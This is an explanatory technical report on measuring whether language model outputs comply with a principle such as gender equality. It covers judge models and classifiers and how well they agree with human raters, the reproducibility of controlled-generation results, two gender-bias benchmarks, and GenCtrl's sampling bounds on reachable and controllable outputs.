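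**Letting the model decide** handles unforeseen cases without interrupting the user, but the result depends on which model is used. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's favoured efficiency. Priorities on social equity and justice did not follow a clear pattern by company, so an organisation that changes models cannot predict from the developer alone how the new model will handle a conflict over gender equality.

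A model might also favour a rule because of its position or label instead of its content. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) describes a test designed to exclude this possibility, using conflicts such as two rules that give different minimum ages for a medicine. The researchers present the rules in both orders, swap their formats, and vary whether the model sees them as "Source 1" and "Source 2" or as a clinical guideline and a product label.

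## Testing whether outputs comply and whether a model can be made to comply

An organisation that has settled what its principle means still needs a test to apply to each output. The compliance rate is the share of outputs that pass, so it depends on the test as well as the outputs.

### Four kinds of test

An exact check is a program that looks for something definite, such as a word or a number of characters. It takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same text, but somebody has to decide what counts as a pass. Lorandi and Belz had models write texts with four given keywords, such as "court", "culture", "communism" and "capitalism". Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, used at least one keyword in 90% of its texts and all four in only 28% when its prompt contained no examples. Even a simple check can make mistakes. A system called C BART included every keyword every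 time, but it scored 98.9% when the program compared dictionary forms of words, probably because the program reduced some words to the wrong form.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a classifier makes. On a standard set of reviews from Yelp, a website for rating businesses, the three sentiment classifiers in the same study had accuracies of 95%, 90% and 86%. The third was right about 98% of the reviews it labelled positive, but it missed 27% of the positive reviews. A sexism classifier with this pattern would rarely flag a fair text but would miss more than a quarter of the sexist ones.

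A judge model applies a written principle directly. Researchers usually check classifiers and judge models against human ratings, but people disagree too. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two people graded legal answers with official answers for reference, and their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used six sets of essays, answers and dialogues that several people had rated, and the raters' agreement was only 0.29 to 0.52 on a similar scale.

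People also read slowly, which limits how rare a failure they can find. If a hospital's staff read 300 reference letters and none belittles a woman's work, the true rate of such letters could still be 1%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no such letters about 5% of the time.

### What judge models get wrong

For *Beyond Case Law*, a judge model and human graders marked GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes:

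| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge model: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the judge put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, while the people put it at 72.0%. The judge tended to fail correct answers that left out details.

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Let s be the share of good texts that the judge passes and f the share of bad texts that it passes. If c is the true compliance rate, the measured rate r is c × s + (1 − c) × f, and therefore

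c = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the table, s is 61.2/72.0, or 0.85, and f is 0.9/28.0, or 0.03. If the same judge passed 70% of another model's answers, the corrected rate would be about 82%, assuming the judge's error rates were the same. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. That would help if a judge missed slights more often in letters about nurses than in letters about surgeons.

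The correction makes the total more accurate but does not identify the faulty letters. If 99% of the letters complied, this judge would fail about 16% of all letters, and only one in 16 of those it failed would actually break the principle.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested three fast, cheap judge models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They compared the models' verdicts with human ones on written criteria for chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays and dialogues. On yes-or-no criteria, the models matched the human verdict 70% to 80% of the time. On graded criteria, they often did much worse. For the essays, the models gave the same level as the human raters 14%, 15% and 30% of the time, while a single human rater matched the average of the others 51% of the time. For one set of chatbot replies, giving every reply the same score would have matched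 the human label 60% of the time, more often than any of the three models did.

The study also included Jev as a fourth judge, a cheaper model that picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. On all seven sets with graded criteria, the four judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the other three gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors, so a vote among several judges would leave most of them uncorrected.

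Some of these errors may be differences in convention. The judges mostly gave lower scores than people did, and for the graded criteria the people had worked from different instructions. If raters share an unwritten habit of scoring generously, a judge given only the written criterion has no access to that habit. An organisation's staff may share similar unwritten habits in how they interpret "portray women and men as equally competent".

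More detailed instructions help only up to a point. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a judge model given detailed rules for identifying communication and collaboration skills in job advertisements sometimes applied them inconsistently. The study recommends that people check the cases the model marks as borderline. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that judge models can approximate human ratings when the criteria are well defined, but that their reliability in other cases needs more study. Five judge models disagreed about the rule on universal equality, which is more direct evidence about norms of portrayal and suggests that such norms are among the harder criteria.

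### Twelve systems tested again

Developers of control methods usually choose their own prompts and classifier when they test their systems, so published scores are hard to compare. Lorandi and Belz ran twelve systems, most of them based on GPT-2, on the same four sets of prompts and averaged the results of three classifiers. For six systems, they could compare the new scores with published ones from the same set of prompts. The table shows the percentage of texts with the requested sentiment or topic.

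| System | Condition | First published | Tested again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

The correlation between old and new scores is only 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. With eight scores, that isn't statistically different from zero. Leaving out one system, DExperts, raises the correlation to 0.74.

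DExperts' new score is what a system would get by ignoring the request, because there were only two sentiments. All three classifiers put the score near 50%, so the choice of classifier can't explain the fall. A difference in how the two teams ran the system seems more likely. Another system, Multi CTG, had to match a sentiment and one of four topics at once. It got the sentiment right in 50.1% of texts, the topic in 24.9% and both in 12.5%, all almost exactly what chance would give. Its control may not have been working in the new test. The study is good evidence that published scores are hard to reproduce, but weaker evidence that these two methods fail.

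The choice of classifier did matter for other systems. GeDi's sentiment score was 95.0% with one classifier, 97.6% with another and 81.0% with the third, the one that missed many positive reviews. Prior CTG scored between 92% and 93% with all three, so two classifiers rank GeDi above Prior CTG and the third ranks it below. A majority vote would raise GeDi's score from an average of 91.2% to 97.4%, because the third classifier would be outvoted nearly every time it disagreed, but the vote wouldn't establish which classifier is right.

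Lorandi and Belz also show that averaging success rates can overstate how often texts meet two conditions at once. Prior CTG produced the right sentiment in 85.5% of texts and the right topic in 64.9%. Earlier papers would typically have reported the average, 75.2%, but only 53.9% of the texts had both. If the two were independent, the expected share would be 0.855 × 0.649, or 55.5%, close to the actual figure. Lorandi and Belz write that PPLM did best at meeting both conditions, but their table lists it at 51.9%.

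Fluency scores changed with the measure too. Lorandi and Belz compared perplexity with SLOR, which subtracts the effect of rare words:

SLOR(S) = ( ln p(S) − ln u(S) ) / length of S

Here p(S) is the probability that a language model gives the sentence, and u(S) is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens without context. On sentiment control, Falcon 40B, a general model prompted without examples, came eleventh of thirteen entries on perplexity but fifth on SLOR. However, SLOR would still penalize a sentence about a male nurse, because "he" is a common word in general but the stereotype makes it improbable after "The nurse said that".

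Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems outperform general language models. They tested only two general models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B, both from 2023, so the conclusion can't be extended to current models. Even small models have since learned to follow most instructions about format and wording. Lorandi and Belz also acknowledge that they used no human raters. They cite earlier research which found that automatic measures of text quality often agree more with each other than with human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch later found the same pattern in judge models.

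### Two gender benchmarks

Sentiment and topic classifiers don't measure equality, so researchers have built separate tests for gender bias. *GenderCARE* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a test with 103,854 prompts. Each prompt names a person or group and offers two descriptions, one biased and one not. For example, the model has to write a text that includes "female" and either "silly" or "intelligent". The main measure, the bias-pair ratio, is the share of the descriptions the model selects that are biased. Two other measures score how toxic the text is and how positively or negatively it treats the group.

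The fourteen models in the main comparison had seven or thirteen billion parameters and are now outdated. Their ratios ranged from 0.37 to 0.57. Choosing at random would give 0.5, so many of the models may have barely distinguished between the two descriptions. Tang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on texts that used the unbiased descriptions, and the scores improved, in some cases by more than half. Part of this gain may come from learning the test's vocabulary, although results on three other gender tests also improved.

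Tang and colleagues list six criteria for a gender benchmark, including realistic prompts and coverage of many gender identities, and judge that only their own benchmark meets all six. But their benchmark asks a model to choose between descriptions, such as calling a woman silly or intelligent, and few users ask a chatbot to do that. Scoring the choice also ignores bias in the rest of the text, so "The intelligent female doctor made coffee for the men" would count as unbiased.

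The Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index of Shan and colleagues is the average of seven scores, multiplied by 100. The scores cover the comparison of meanings and the maths problems, as well as whether a model keeps using a person's pronouns, whether sentiment and toxicity change with the pronoun, and which pronouns the model chooses for people with particular jobs or traits. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 scored among the highest of the 22 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

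Several of the seven scores measure only sameness, so a model whose texts were equally toxic for every pronoun would get a perfect "non-toxicity score".

The scores for jobs and traits compare a model's choice of pronouns with an even spread:

1 − average over prompts of Σ (O − 1/G)²

O is the share of texts that use a given set of pronouns, and G is the number of sets. Shan and colleagues leave out "they" here because models use it so often, so ten sets remain. A model that wrote "he" for every job would score 0.10, and one that divided every job evenly between "he" and "she" would score 0.60. To get a perfect score, a model would have to use "xe", "thon" and the other newer forms as often as "he". No model used any of these newer forms without being asked to, so the score ranks models against a target that none of them approaches. It does detect real imbalances, such as Claude 4 Sonnet's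 use of "she" in 72% of its texts about people's jobs.

Neither benchmark covers all six conditions that one can derive from a gender-equality principle:

| Condition | GenderCARE | Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index |
|---|---|---|
| No demeaning claims | Yes, through word choice and toxicity | No, only whether toxicity differs |
| Neutral wording | No | No, and texts without pronouns can lower the score |
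| Balanced portrayal | No | No |
| Equal representation | No | Partly, through pronouns for jobs and traits |
| Gender swap | Partly, by comparing attitudes to groups | Yes, but with coarse measures |
| Equal service | No | No |

The index does not test balanced portrayal, which is its most serious omission for the principle of equal competence. To test it, a benchmark would need texts in which women and men appear together, and a judge able to compare their standing and the credit they receive. The index can also penalise neutral wording. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored low on pronoun use, and almost half of its texts in that test contained no pronouns. Because the index averages seven scores, a good result on maths problems can make up for a poor one on jobs, which is the same problem that affected Prior CTG.

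### Reachable and controllable outputs

A benchmark measures what a model writes in response to fixed prompts. If the results are poor, the developer needs to know whether better instructions could help at all. *GenCtrl* takes two concepts from control theory to answer this. A dialogue begins with a starting prompt x₀. At each turn, someone gives the model an input from a set U of available inputs, the model writes a text, and a test converts the text into an outcome y. The reachable set contains every outcome that some choice of inputs can produce:

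R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ from U lead from x₀ to y at turn t }

The model is controllable on a set of outcomes if it can reach all of them from every starting prompt. Because "every" is very strict, GenCtrl also defines the α-controllable set, the outcomes reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting prompts.

In Anna Weber's case, x₀ could be the manager's request for a reference letter, and U could contain the hospital's different wordings of the equal-competence instruction. The outcome is either "complies" or "fails". For an attribute that comes in degrees, such as formality, GenCtrl divides the scale into bins and accepts a small error γ.

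No one can try every possible input, so the toolkit draws inputs at random. It disregards any outcome that occurs with a probability below p. An outcome with a probability of at least p is missing from all m samples with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. If there are N possible outcomes, the chance of missing at least one such outcome is at most N × (1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping this chance below δ requires

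m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

With two outcomes and both δ and p at 0.05, the second expression is log(0.025)/log(0.95), or 71.9, so 72 samples are enough. The hospital would draw an instruction at random 72 times, have the model write a letter each time, and test the letters. If none complied, it could conclude with at least 95% confidence that its instructions produce a compliant letter less than 5% of the time. It would then need different instructions, another method of control or another model.

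The bound makes no assumptions about how the model works. In a check on Gemma3-4B, it required 104 samples when about 40 would have been enough. Rarer outcomes require far more samples. One example in the paper tests whether a model can keep toxicity within a certain range, with eight bins, δ at 0.05 and p at 0.001. The formula gives 5,073 samples, but the paper reports 2,204, apparently because the calculation mixed two logarithm bases.

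These figures apply to a single starting prompt. To estimate the α-controllable set, GenCtrl samples k starting prompts, finds the reachable set for each, and keeps only the outcomes that appear in all of them. An outcome that is reachable from fewer than 1 − α of prompts survives this with a probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. The number of prompts needed is

k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits the error from outcomes wrongly kept and δ_C is the accepted risk of exceeding that limit. The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C) × (1 − δ)ᵏ.

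With α at 0.1 and both ε and δ_C at 0.05, k is 57. Generating 72 letters for each of the 57 requests would not be enough, because the overall confidence would be 0.95 × 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5%. The hospital needs much higher confidence in its estimate of each reachable set. If it sets δ_C at 0.03 and δ at 0.0003, it needs 62 requests and 172 letters for each, or 10,664 letters in total, for an overall confidence of 95%.

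Keeping only the outcomes that appear for every sampled prompt is a strict rule. If the model can reach a compliant letter from 95% of all requests, compliance would appear for all 62 sampled requests only about 4% of the time. Passing is good evidence of control, but an outcome that fails may still be reachable from most requests.

### The formality experiment

In the main text experiment, the researchers asked SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B for a story with a given degree of formality between 0% and 100%. A classifier scored each answer. If the score didn't match the request, the researchers gave the model both figures and had it try again, for up to five turns. The dialogues started from various openings unrelated to formality.

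Without examples, none of the three models could reach the whole range of formality within five turns. When the first request included five examples of different formality, Qwen and Gemma reached the whole range, but SmolLM3 did not. Five examples and one attempt worked better than no examples and five attempts for Qwen and Gemma, but worse for SmolLM3.

Feedback often made the models overshoot, even though they had been told both the target and their score. In one dialogue, Qwen was asked for 96.31% formality and its first answer scored 99.72%. After being told that this was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. It then changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and finally back again. These answers were all within the experiment's tolerance of ten percentage points, so the error was small, but four rounds of criticism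 had almost no effect. Feedback worked better in another dialogue, where Qwen was asked for 25.65% and scored 12.27%, then 25.24%.

Qwen succeeded partly by imitating examples. It tended to pick the one closest to the requested figure and change a few words. This suggests that a few well-chosen letters in the prompt could help a model follow a principle about portrayal more than repeated criticism would, though the study did not test compliance with any principle.

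The same three models had trouble with some exact requests. With examples and feedback, Gemma could reach 80% of the string lengths from one to ten characters. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, Gemma could reach 61% of the range, SmolLM3 18% and Qwen 7%. Qwen sometimes wrote stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. But Qwen was the only one that was fully controllable when asked for an odd or an even number. Without examples, even the study's largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, while random answers would miss by 33.

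### Reachable is not reliable

An outcome counts as reachable if it occurs once in the samples. If only one of the hospital's 72 letters complies, "complies" is in the reachable set, but the hospital would still be unwise to use the tool. To measure reliability, the hospital has to use the same instruction for every letter and count how many comply. If all 72 do, it can be 95% confident that the true compliance rate for that instruction is at least 96%.

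In the same study, the researchers asked two image generators for pictures with specific colour saturations. The pictures covered the whole range from 0% to 100%, but the correlation between the requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The models could therefore produce any saturation, but asking for a particular one had almost no effect on the result.

SmolLM3 had the opposite problem with odd and even numbers. It usually gave the kind of number requested, but it was not controllable because from some conversation openings it did not produce both kinds. A model can have a high average compliance rate and still never comply on some prompts.

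A fully controllable model can reach both "complies" and "fails" from every request, so it can also be made to write a demeaning letter. That makes full controllability the wrong goal for a norm. The hospital would rather have "fails" outside the reachable set, but establishing this takes many letters. To detect a failure that occurs once in 10,000 letters, with δ still at 0.05, the first bound requires nearly 37,000 letters for a single request.

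The guarantees also hold only for the inputs, starting prompts and test that the evaluator chose. Random sampling can miss an unusual instruction that works perfectly, or one that a malicious user would find. If the hospital samples requests about nurses, the result does not cover requests about surgeons. If its judge model passes a letter containing "Anna is as competent as any man", that letter counts as compliant however many samples the hospital takes.
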